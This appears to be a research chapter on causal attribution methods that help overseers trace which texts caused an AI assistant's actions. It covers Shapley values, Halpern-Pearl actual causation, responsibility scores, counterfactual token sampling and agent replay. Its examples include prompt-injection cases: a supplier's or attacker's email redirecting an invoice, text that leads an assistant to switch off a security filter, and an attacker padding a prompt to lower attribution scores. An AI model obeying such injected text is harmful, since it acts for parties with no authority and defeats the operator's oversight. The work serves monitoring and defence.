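Testing an overseer's questions about instructions often takes much less computation. Removing the operator's instruction is enough to distinguish all three models in the table. For the spending limit, running the model at £90 and £110 shows whether the probability rises or falls. But each test answers only one question, so attribution scores can still help an overseer choose what to test.

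### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different result and checked the proof by computer. It concerns collinear inputs, which carry nearly the same information, such as a loan applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. When a developer trains the same kind of model twice, one version may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on the ratio. No ranking can then have all three of these properties:

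- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the order of the scores in each model.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every trained version.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one of every two inputs above the other. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

The proof takes four lines. If two models order a pair of inputs in opposite ways, any fixed order must be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found such unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained versions of a model and reporting ties between inputs that the average can't separate.

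They are also wrong to say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, because Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy both. The theorem is about what someone can infer from such scores.

The result on rankings has little bearing on a single incident with a language model. The conflict in the theorem is between different trained models, while an overseer investigating one action has one model with fixed parameters and doesn't need a ranking that would also hold for others. This is true even when two texts make the same request and so may look like collinear inputs. O and E tie in the invoice example because of how that one model responds to the texts.

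The result matters more when a developer replaces the model. If operators' instructions and later requests nearly always agreed during training, one version might learn to rely on the instructions and the next on the requests. The two versions would behave alike until an instruction and a request conflicted. An overseer who has shown by testing that the assistant follows the operator's instructions over requests in incoming email should therefore repeat the test on each new version.

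## When is an instruction an actual cause of an output?

Shapley values give the operator's instruction and the email line equal scores both when either text alone is enough to get the invoice sent and when both are needed. Theories of actual causation distinguish these cases. They concern what caused this invoice to go to finance today, not what generally makes assistants forward invoices.

The simplest theory is the but-for test, which courts use. One event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. This is the yes-or-no version of a leave-one-out score, and redundant texts defeat it in the same way. To see how, let O be 1 if the operator's instruction is present, E be 1 if the email line is present, and A be 1 if the assistant sends the invoice to finance. If we round the probabilities in the invoice example to 0 or 1, we get

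A = O or E

When both texts are present, changing either one to 0 leaves A at 1. In this case, called overdetermination, neither text passes the but-for test, although the assistant wouldn't have sent the invoice without at least one of them.

The test also fails under preemption, where one cause produces the effect first and stops a backup from doing so. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Most people would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

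### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one. Factors outside the model fix the values of some variables, and the equations determine the rest, with no variable depending on itself, even indirectly. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a chosen value and recompute everything that depends on it. In the invoice example, outside factors determine whether the operator and the supplier wrote their texts, and the equation A = O or E determines the action.

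Let X be one or more variables, with the values they actually had. Under the 2015 definition, X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X really had those values, and the outcome really happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and W had kept its actual values.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

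In symbols, if w stands for the actual values of W and x′ for some other value of X, AC2 requires that

[X ← x′, W ← w] makes the outcome false

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. Halpern proves this for all three versions of the definition. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together also count as a cause.

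In the model A = O or E, changing only one of O and E leaves A at 1 whether or not we hold the other fixed, so neither text satisfies AC2 by itself. Changing both makes A equal 0, so the two texts together are the cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. If the assistant had needed both texts, the equation would be A = O and E, and each text would be a cause by itself. The definition therefore separates two of the patterns that had identical Shapley values. In the other pattern, each text added 0.45 to the probability, which a yes-or-no equation can represent only with a further variable for chance.

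The 2005 definition differs in AC2, which allows us to set the variables in W to values they didn't actually have. To test O, we can set E to 0, which makes A depend on O. To limit this freedom, the definition also requires that, when X has its actual value, the outcome still happens if we make only some of the changes to W, and also if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. O meets this requirement because the assistant sends the invoice when O is 1, whatever E is. The same is true of E, so under the 2005 definition each text is a cause.

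An example about a prisoner illustrates the words "only some of the changes". One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 definition counted loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because the loading would have made the difference if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version does not count it, because if we remove only the third man's shot, the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded.

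The choice between the 2005 and 2015 definitions affects how we assess safety instructions. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Similarly, suppose a system prompt forbids revealing passwords and nobody asks for one. Under the 2005 definition, the instruction is a cause of the passwords staying secret, because the definition lets us imagine that somebody had asked. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the instruction together with the fact that nobody asked. An overseer who used the 2005 definition to count how often the instruction protected a password would include every conversation in which nobody asked for one.

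Halpern (2008, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*) had already concluded that structural equations alone aren't enough to determine what caused what. He added a ranking of how normal situations are, so that we can ignore scenarios less normal than what happened. This works for the coffee example, since most people never meet an assassin. It is harder to apply to an assistant that receives an attack every few hours, because it isn't clear whether a conversation with an attack is abnormal.

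### When one text gets there first

Suppose a different mail assistant keeps a list of tasks. It reads the new mail first and adds whatever the mail requests. Then it goes through the operator's instructions and adds anything that is missing. Let R_E be 1 if the email line puts the invoice on the list, and R_O be 1 if the operator's instruction does. The equations are:

R_E = E

R_O = O and not R_E

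A = R_E or R_O

| O | E | R_E | R_O | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows what happened. If we delete the email line, the operator's instruction puts the invoice on the list instead and the assistant still sends it, so the line fails the but-for test. But if we delete the line while holding R_O at its actual value of 0, nothing puts the invoice on the list and A becomes 0, so the email line is an actual cause.

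The operator's instruction is not an actual cause of the output. Deleting it changes nothing, even with other variables held at their actual values, because R_O was already 0. It isn't part of a joint cause either, since the email line meets AC2 without it. The 2005 definition gives the same result. Setting E to 0 doesn't show that O is a cause, because returning R_O to its actual value of 0 would then stop the assistant from sending the invoice even with O present.

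This assistant takes the same action as the first one in all four contexts. Every removal test on the two texts therefore gives the same results for both assistants, as do Shapley values. Any method that satisfies implementation invariance must also give them the same scores. Rewriting the texts, for example so that the email names a different department, might reveal a difference between the assistants. But both could have the same special procedure for conflicting requests, in which case they would match on the rewritten texts too. To tell them apart, an overseer would then have to examine or change the steps between the input and the action.

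The difference matters because the second assistant took an order from a supplier, who has no authority over it. The result suited the operator only because the supplier happened to ask for the same thing. A later email could ask for something that the operator's instructions don't mention, and the assistant might put that on its list too. A developer could fix this by changing how the list is built, but couldn't tell from the four rows of inputs and actions that a fix was needed.

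The same structure occurs in ordinary decisions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. A man with her score would have failed the credit check, and a woman with a better score would still have been rejected, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to attribute the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit. The theory of actual causation holds fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have received the loan, so her gender caused the rejection.

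### Who chooses the variables?

The verdict about the second assistant depends on including R_E and R_O in the model. If we leave them out, the equation is A = O or E again, and the two texts are jointly the cause. Critics object that people can get the verdict they want by choosing suitable variables.

Halpern gives an example in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Suppose we add a variable for "match without lightning" and say that the forest burns if there is lightning or a match without lightning. Since there was lightning, the new variable is actually 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes the only cause. We can do the same with the first mail assistant. Adding a variable for "email line without operator's instruction" makes the operator's instruction the sole cause, while adding one for the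 reverse makes the email line the sole cause.

Halpern considers this an advantage. He thinks the variables express what we care about, so someone who includes a mechanism in the causal model cares whether the outcome came about through it. That is reasonable when everyone agrees on the question, but it doesn't help much when an operator and a supplier disagree about whose text was responsible and each has their own causal model.

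We can settle some of these disputes by requiring each variable to stand for a distinct step that someone could change separately. The task list qualifies because an overseer can read it and delete an entry. "Email line without operator's instruction" does not qualify because it is only a name for a combination of inputs. To keep it at 0 after deleting the operator's instruction, we would have to delete the email line too, which would test both texts together.

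In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues for the related principle that we should treat a possible cause as a real one unless the value of some other variable, which isn't itself a cause, shows that something blocked it. For the second assistant, R_O being 0 provides this evidence. Dyrkolbotn also objects to how the 2015 definition handles Suzy and Billy, because it has us imagine that Billy throws accurately, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock still misses, which the model's own equations make impossible. The objection has less force for software, since an overseer can delete the email line, stop the operator's instruction from adding to the list, and run the assistant to see what it does.

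Relevance propagation also responds to what happens between input and output, but it can't identify actual causes because its scores depend on how the arithmetic is written. If an engineer writes the "or" equation as e + o(1 − e), E gets a relevance of 1 and O gets 0, which matches the verdict for the second assistant. But the engineer might choose this form for convenience in an assistant that has no task list and reads both texts together. The scores would then wrongly indicate that the email had blocked the operator's instruction.

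The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this grouping problem in the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃, because each input is a but-for cause, and therefore an actual cause, whatever the order of multiplication. But the same problem would arise under this definition if an overseer treated every intermediate number in a network as a variable.

The verdict can also depend on which alternative values we allow. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under the 2015 definition, Julie is the only cause of his death if she could have given nothing, but she and Jane are jointly the cause if her only alternative was half a dose. A hint in an email could be like Jane's half dose, and a firm instruction from the operator like Julie's full one. Whether the hint is part of the cause may then depend on whether the overseer considers deleting the instruction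 or only weakening it. The comparison should fit the decision at hand, so an operator who is considering softer wording needs to know what the assistant would do under that wording.

### Producing an action and making a difference to it

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, which the but-for test checks. The other is production, in which the cause brings about the outcome through a connected chain of events. The two usually occur together, which is why we have one word for both.

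In the second mail assistant, the email line produced the sending, since it put the invoice on the list that the assistant worked through. But the sending didn't depend on the line, because without it, the operator's instruction would have caused the sending anyway.

An event can also depend on something that didn't produce it. In Hall's example, a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy plane that would have stopped a bomber from reaching its target. The bombing depends on the pilot's shot, but the shot didn't start any chain of events that led to the bombs falling. Similarly, a security filter might be about to block an outgoing message when text in another email leads the assistant to turn the filter off. The user's request produces the message, but whether it goes out also depends on the other email.

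The Halpern-Pearl definition counts both kinds of cause. The email line counts when the backup is held fixed, and the text that disabled the filter counts because it passes the but-for test. The definition is useful for finding everything that mattered, but an overseer still has to work out what each cause did. An overseer who looked only for the text that prompted the message would find the user's request and miss the attack on the filter.

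### Missed causes inside a network

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to research on the internals of neural networks. Much of this research uses activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on an altered prompt, records one component's activity, and inserts it into a run on the original prompt. If the output changes, the component affects it. Mueller argues that this approach systematically misses redundant causes. If two neurons each push a third nearly to its maximum, disabling either one has little effect, and the researcher may conclude that neither matters.

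Preemption also occurs in networks. Researchers have found backup heads, attention heads that take over when others are disabled, and the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for a missing one. According to Mueller, disabling components one at a time would find the main component but miss its backup, but this is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If it replaces the main component completely, disabling the main component doesn't change the output, just as deleting the email line doesn't stop the second assistant.

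A better test, based on AC2, is to record the backup's activity in the original run, then disable the main component while holding the backup at its recorded level. If the output changes, the main component was a cause in the original run. A researcher who doesn't know which component is the backup has to search through combinations, and there are too many to try them all.

For this reason, Mueller recommends searching step by step for sets of components that matter together, and activating inactive components as well as disabling active ones. The same approach works for prompts. In the invoice example, deleting either text makes little difference, but adding either one to a context with neither makes a large difference. However, adding a text shows only what it can do, which doesn't establish that it caused the output in the original context. In the second assistant, the operator's instruction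 is enough to get the invoice sent when the email line is absent, but it wasn't a cause when both were present.

It is unclear how often complete redundancy occurs inside large language models, and when Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in them. He thought effects would often add up, so that removing any one component would still make a measurable difference. This gives little reassurance about prompts, because anyone, including an attacker, can repeat the same request in a prompt as often as they like.

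Mueller also warns that dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. A hiker sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks, and survives. His ducking depended on the boulder, and his survival depended on his ducking. But he would also have survived without the boulder, so it would be odd to say that the boulder saved him.

Suppose an attacker's email tells an assistant to send an invoice to an outside address. The assistant gets suspicious, checks the operator's instructions, and sends the invoice to finance as usual. It checked because of the email, and without the check it would have obeyed the email. But if the email had never arrived, the invoice would still have gone to finance. An overseer who traced the delivery to the check and the check to the email might wrongly list the email as a cause of the correct delivery. The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this mistake because removing the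 email leaves the delivery unchanged, whether or not we hold the check fixed.

We can't solve the problem by ignoring every step that doesn't affect the final output. An earlier study of how a small model, Pythia 70M, continues numbered lists had found a component that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not what activated it. Mueller traced the component's own activity and found earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. Similarly, we need to know about the attack to understand why an assistant checked its instructions, even though the attack didn't change where the invoice went.

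### How responsible is each text?

Actual causation is all-or-nothing, but an overseer may want to know how much each cause mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change from their actual values before the outcome depended on this cause. Something that isn't a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote was decisive and has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

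*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) gives a simpler procedure for inputs that don't affect each other. The procedure was designed for regions of an image, but it also works for texts. To test a text, we look for a group of other texts where removing any or all of them leaves the action unchanged, but removing the whole group and the tested text changes it. The size of the smallest such group is k. For O in the first mail assistant, the group contains only E, so k is 1 and O has responsibility 1/2. The paper keeps the older definition of causation because its aim is to identify single causes, and the 2015 version would often return groups.

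The next table compares these measures for three assistants. The Shapley values use the yes-or-no equations, so they add up to 1.

| How the assistant decides | Actual cause (2015) | Responsibility of O | Responsibility of E | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either text is enough | O and E together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both texts are needed | O and E separately | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The email acts first, with the instruction as backup | E | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

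Responsibility distinguishes all three cases, partly because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. But *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that it considers only the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets there are. Suppose the operator's instruction alone is enough to get the invoice sent, while two emails are enough only together, because one asks the assistant to forward the invoice to "accounts" and the other explains that "accounts" means finance. Each of the three texts has responsibility 1/2, but their Shapley values are 2/3 for the instruction and 1/6 for each email, which better reflect that the instruction works alone.

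In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) discuss the same pattern in databases, where they want to know which facts are responsible for the answer to a query. They agree that a fact sufficient by itself should score higher than one that needs another fact, but they don't think the axioms make Shapley values the only reasonable choice for yes-or-no outcomes. Linearity involves adding outcomes, and two true outcomes add up to 2, which isn't a yes or a no. Completeness makes the scores add up to 1 however many facts are relevant, so one new fact can change all the others' scores.

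An attacker could lower the score of the operator's instruction by adding redundant requests. If a second email also asks the assistant to send the invoice to finance, and any of the three texts is enough, the Shapley value of the operator's instruction falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the assistant's tendency to follow its operator hasn't changed. Responsibility falls by the same amount, so switching to that measure wouldn't help in this case.

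The measures disagree most sharply about preemption. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) compares Chockler and Halpern's measure with one based on Shapley values. Billy, whose rock arrived too late, gets 0 under the first and 1/2 under the second. Baier and colleagues see some reason to prefer equal scores, because Suzy and Billy did the same thing with the same information.

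That argument is about judging people and doesn't apply to texts. If we want to know which text caused the invoice to be sent, the operator's instruction should get a responsibility score of 0 in the second assistant. But suppose an attacker plants a command that has no effect because the operator's instruction takes effect first. The command's score is also 0, even though the attacker did everything necessary for the attack to succeed. An overseer deciding whether to block the attacker shouldn't rely on that score.

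### Finding the causes by computer

To check whether a set of variables is a cause, we may have to try many ways of holding the others fixed. Each variable can be changed, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation, so a model with n variables has up to 3ⁿ combinations. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

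*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal cause of a neural network's output under the 2015 definition. The user supplies a structural causal model of the inputs with yes-or-no variables. For a proposed cause, the algorithm leaves undecided how to treat the other variables and calculates the range of the network's possible outputs. If every output in the range gives the original outcome, the algorithm rules out all the combinations of treatments that the range covers. If every output gives a different outcome, it has confirmed the cause. Otherwise, it decides how to treat one more variable and calculates the ranges again.

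In tests on artificial data, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 variables (about 23 trillion combinations) within three minutes. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Trying the combinations one by one stopped working above 20 variables.

Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 percent had exactly one, and 18.3 percent had none because no permitted change moved the output far enough to count. These figures come from randomly generated models, so we can't assume they hold for prompts. But they show that an output can have several minimal causes, so a tool that returns only one may leave out a text the overseer needed to know about.

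Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags American households receiving food assistance for review. Ten of its 20 yes-or-no features follow from the other ten. For example, two simpler features determine whether a household has an elderly or disabled member. When the researchers ignored these connections, the median number of causes per household profile rose from 23 to 50. They classed 14.9 percent of the causes found this way as spurious, because the decision no longer changed once the dependent features had been updated. That figure comes from only 11 profiles, and the researchers describe it as specific to this case. The corresponding figure for the artificial data was 5.0 percent.

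Calling these sets "spurious" is a stricter judgement than the definition supports. Ignoring the connections holds the dependent features at their actual values, which AC2 allows, so the sets still meet AC2. The definition can reject them only because a smaller set would do. An overseer should let the dependent features update when asking which realistic changes would have altered a decision, but may have good reason to hold some of them fixed when asking which features the network relied on.

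Texts in an assistant's context can also depend on each other. If the assistant summarises an email and later acts on the summary, the email can still influence the action through the summary after it is deleted from the final context. The overseer can keep the summary fixed to test whether the email had any other influence, or have the assistant rewrite the summary without the email to measure its whole effect. Treating the email and the summary as unrelated would confuse these two measurements.

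The algorithm is still far from handling a language model with hundreds of passages in its context. It also treats the network as a single equation, so it wouldn't detect one text preempting another inside the network. It would produce the same result for both mail assistants unless the causal model included the task list.

Applying the definition requires checking whether any set of variables reveals a dependence when held fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues propose choosing sets of variables to hold fixed at random and averaging the results, which gives a graded score and avoids an exhaustive search. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. A limited sample can still miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under different conditions,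 and somebody would have to build one for an assistant.

For a single incident, an overseer may not need either method. Four texts and two recorded steps, such as entries in a task list, have at most 729 combinations, and the overseer can run the assistant several times on each. The result depends on having recorded the right steps. If the email blocked the operator's instruction inside the model without leaving a trace in the log, the overseer would still conclude from all 729 combinations that the two texts jointly caused the output.

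## How can dependence be measured when the model samples its words and acts over many steps?

An assistant can act differently in two runs on the same context, so an overseer can learn little from one changed run. Suppose that in the invoice example, the assistant withholds the invoice in 5 percent of runs with the operator's instruction and 10 percent without it. An overseer deletes the instruction, leaves the email line in place and runs the assistant once, and the invoice doesn't go to finance. That result is only twice as likely without the instruction as with it, so it is weak evidence that sending the invoice depended on the instruction.

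The overseer would need about 435 runs of each context to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. If the email line were missing, deleting the instruction would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.05, and a handful of runs would be enough to detect the drop.

Suppose an assistant leaks a file in 2 percent of runs and has just done so. The overseer deletes a sentence from the prompt, runs the assistant again and sees no leak. This is weak evidence that the leak depended on that sentence, because the overseer would probably have seen no leak after deleting any other sentence, or none. The overseer should compare many new runs with the sentence to many without it, and leave out the run that prompted the investigation.

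### What usually happens, and what would have happened this time

An overseer can use repeated runs to answer the interventional question of how often the assistant would send the invoice if the operator's instruction were absent. In the example, it would do so 90 percent of the time. The overseer could instead ask the counterfactual question of whether the assistant would have sent the invoice on this occasion if the instruction had been absent and every random draw had come out the same.

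In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) answer such questions by separating the network, which computes the probabilities, from the sampler, which uses random numbers to choose a token. They change the text, recompute the probabilities, and reuse the random numbers from the original run. Starting both runs from the same random seed isn't enough, because the changed text may have a different number of tokens.

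Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. Suppose the next token is "finance" with probability 0.6 or "legal" with probability 0.4. The sampler takes the logarithm of each probability, which gives −0.51 and −0.92. It then draws a separate random number for each token by picking u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). Suppose these numbers are 0.20 for "finance" and 0.50 for "legal". The sampler adds them to the logarithms, which gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, and chooses "finance" because its total is higher. With this method, each token's chance of being chosen equals its original probability.

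For the counterfactual, the probabilities change and the random numbers stay the same:

| Probabilities of "finance" and "legal" | Total for "finance" | Total for "legal" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.50 = −0.42 | finance |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.50 = −0.70 | finance |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.20 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.50 = −0.19 | legal |

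In the second row, the choice would have stayed the same whatever the random numbers were, because "finance" became more likely and "legal" less likely. This follows from a property called counterfactual stability, which means that another token can replace the original only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. In the third row, the answer depends on the random numbers. Of the runs that originally produced "finance", five in six would still have produced it, compared with half of all runs with fresh random numbers.

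To test the method, Chatzi and colleagues replaced one token in each of many answers from two models and regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones. In one story about a sea captain, deleting the word "trusty" changed only the last few words. The method therefore preserves more of the original text, as intended, but these tests can't establish that its answers are correct, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

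If nobody saved the random numbers used in sampling, an overseer can still work out which ones were possible. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to draw random numbers consistent with the words the model chose, then use them to generate alternatives. Each draw gives one possible answer, so repeating the process gives a range. The method also works for changes to the model itself. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to study how training affects a particular output, by asking how sentences written by Llama 3 8B would have read if its instruction-tuned version had written them.

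### Why the answer depends on the sampler

Other samplers choose tokens with the same probabilities but give different counterfactual answers. A common one, inverse transform sampling, divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random point. Suppose the tokens are "legal", "finance" and "sales", in that order, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The random point 0.75 falls on "finance". If a change to the prompt makes the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, "finance" ends at 0.70 and the same point falls on "sales".

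If the tokens had been listed in the order "legal", "sales", "finance", the point 0.75 would have fallen on "finance" both times. Gumbel-max would also have kept "finance", because the probabilities of "finance" and "sales" both grew by half. An overseer could therefore get a different answer about the prompt's effect just because an engineer listed the tokens in another order.

The range of possible answers can be wide. If a change lowers the probability of an action from 0.6 to 0.5, between one sixth and five sixths of the runs that included the action would still have included it, depending on the sampler. Rerunning the model any number of times with fresh random numbers cannot narrow this range. The choice of sampler matters much less for large effects. If the email line is absent and deleting the operator's instruction lowers the probability of sending the invoice from 0.90 to 0.05,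 the model would still have sent it in at most 6 percent of the runs where it originally did, whatever the sampler.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a proof about samplers that add independent random numbers from a single distribution to the tokens' scores and pick the highest total. When there are more than two tokens, that distribution must be Gumbel. They adopt this family of samplers largely because researchers have long used it to model human choices, and they acknowledge that other samplers also have counterfactual stability.

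If the assistant's software used a particular sampler, the counterfactual question has a definite answer. But two operators could run the same model with different samplers and see the same rates of every action in every context. It would be strange to conclude that an instruction changed the action for one operator but not the other. Relevance propagation has a similar problem, since its scores depend on how an engineer arranges a multiplication. When the counterfactual answer depends on the sampler, an overseer has good reason to rely on the interventional result.

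### When every later step chooses again

Developers often want to know which decision in a long run led to a bad outcome. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that language models asked to read a log and name the responsible step are right only about 14 percent of the time on one benchmark. Shah's software returns to a step, resamples the assistant's decision from the same context, and lets the run continue. It does this many times and compares the outcomes with the original one. It can also replace an action, a tool result, part of the context or the model, so an overseer could use it to delete an instruction partway through a run.

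Resampling an early step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, uses a chain of four steps to analyse this problem. We can think of them as choosing a greeting, searching for a record, choosing a date format and calling a tool. The first three are coin tosses that come out 0 or 1. The tool call copies the search result with probability 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. The greeting and date format have no effect on the outcome, which is

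outcome = 0.5 × search result + 0.5 × tool call

In the run under investigation, the search result and the tool call were both 1, so the outcome was 1. The tool call copies the search result when a random number is below 0.9, and in this run the number was 0.77.

A step's total effect is the average outcome after resampling that step and letting later steps respond, minus the actual outcome. If later steps use fresh random numbers, resampling the greeting also produces a new search and a new tool call. The average outcome is then 0.50, compared with an actual outcome of 1, so the greeting has a total effect of −0.50. The search has the same total effect, even though, of the two, only the search matters to the outcome.

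If later steps reuse their original random numbers, a new greeting does not change the outcome, so its total effect is 0. A new search result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tool call copies that result because the call's random number is still 0.77. The average outcome is again 0.50, so the search's total effect is still −0.50.

The direct effect of a step is its effect when all later steps are held at the choices the model actually made. With the tool call held at 1, a new search gives an average outcome of 0.75, so its direct effect is −0.25. The mediated effect is the part that comes from changes in later steps. Mahale calculates it by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect with shared random numbers.

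| Step | Total effect, fresh random numbers | Total effect, shared random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Date format | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The direct effect relies on cases where the new search result is 0 but the tool call is held at 1. The assistant makes a tool call that contradicts the search result only one time in ten, and an overseer should be cautious about a direct effect that depends on such rare behaviour.

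### When a decisive step scores zero

Sharing random numbers gives irrelevant steps a score of zero, but a relevant step can also score zero. On about one run in ten, the random number for the tool call is 0.9 or higher, so the tool call does the opposite of the search. One of them is then 1 and the other 0, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the search finds. The search's total effect is exactly zero because its direct effect, which has a size of 0.25, and a mediated effect of the same size cancel out.

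In 9.7 percent of the 20,000 runs Mahale simulated, the tool call did the opposite of the search. The two effects cancel exactly only because the formula weights the search and the tool call equally. With unequal weights, they would still partly cancel on those runs, and the total effect would understate how much the search did.

We can separate the effects of the steps using fresh random numbers if we compare each step with the next one instead of with the original run. In the first run, the average outcome is 0.50 if the assistant starts again from the greeting, 0.50 from the search, 0.95 from the date format and 0.95 from the tool call, and the actual outcome was 1. The greeting and the date format therefore didn't change the expected outcome, while the search raised it by 0.45 and the tool call raised it by 0.05. On the runs where the effects cancel, the search still moves the expected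 outcome by 0.45, up or down depending on what it finds, and the tool call moves it back by the same amount. This comparison works even if nobody saved the original random numbers.

A score of zero can also mean that the assistant always makes the same choice. If the tool call copied the search every time, sampling it again would never change anything. Similarly, if an assistant always obeys its operator, sampling its decision again would give a score of zero, even though deleting the instruction might change the decision completely. Overseers who want to know about an instruction's effect should therefore change the instruction, not only resample the decisions that followed it.

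Direct and mediated effects can also have opposite signs without cancelling exactly. For example, a retrieved document might support approving a loan but also lead a later check to raise a warning. In a version of the chain with opposing effects, Mahale finds a total effect of 0.30, a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of 0.40. The mediated effect is 133 percent of the total, so calling it a share makes no sense. An overseer should report the two effects separately, with their signs.

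Shah's rule and Mahale's measure can also identify different steps. Shah's rule identified the tool call in all 60 simulated runs of the chain, but in 52 of them the search had the largest total effect with shared random numbers. Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong, because Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome was settled, while Mahale's measure finds the choice that affected the outcome most.

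All of Mahale's results come from derivations and simulations. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether the steps that mattered can be identified from the records kept by existing monitoring tools, but didn't run it because no suitable live system was available. The simulations confirm that the calculations are correct for a chain with known rules, but not that the calculations would work on a deployed assistant.

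Chatzi and colleagues measured direct and total effects in Llama 3 8B. They had the model invent census records, changed each person's sex, and regenerated the income, reusing the random numbers from the original sampling. For the direct effect, they kept everything else written before the income, including occupation, and for the total effect, they let the model rewrite everything after the person's sex. In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Men and women had identical median incomes in the original records, so comparing the medians would have missed this.

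### Influence through the assistant's own words

An operator's instruction can work in the same indirect way. The assistant may first write "I'll forward this to finance" and then call the mail tool mainly because it wrote that. Suppose the assistant sends the invoice with probability 0.90 when the instruction is present and the email line is absent. If the overseer deletes the instruction but keeps the announcement, the probability might fall to 0.80. If the overseer also lets the assistant write a new announcement, it falls to 0.05. The instruction then has a total effect of 0.85, of which 0.10 is direct and 0.75 works through the announcement.

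An overseer who keeps the announcement must also keep it labelled as the assistant's own words. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment in which other researchers presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, tool or memory. Changing the label shifted the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

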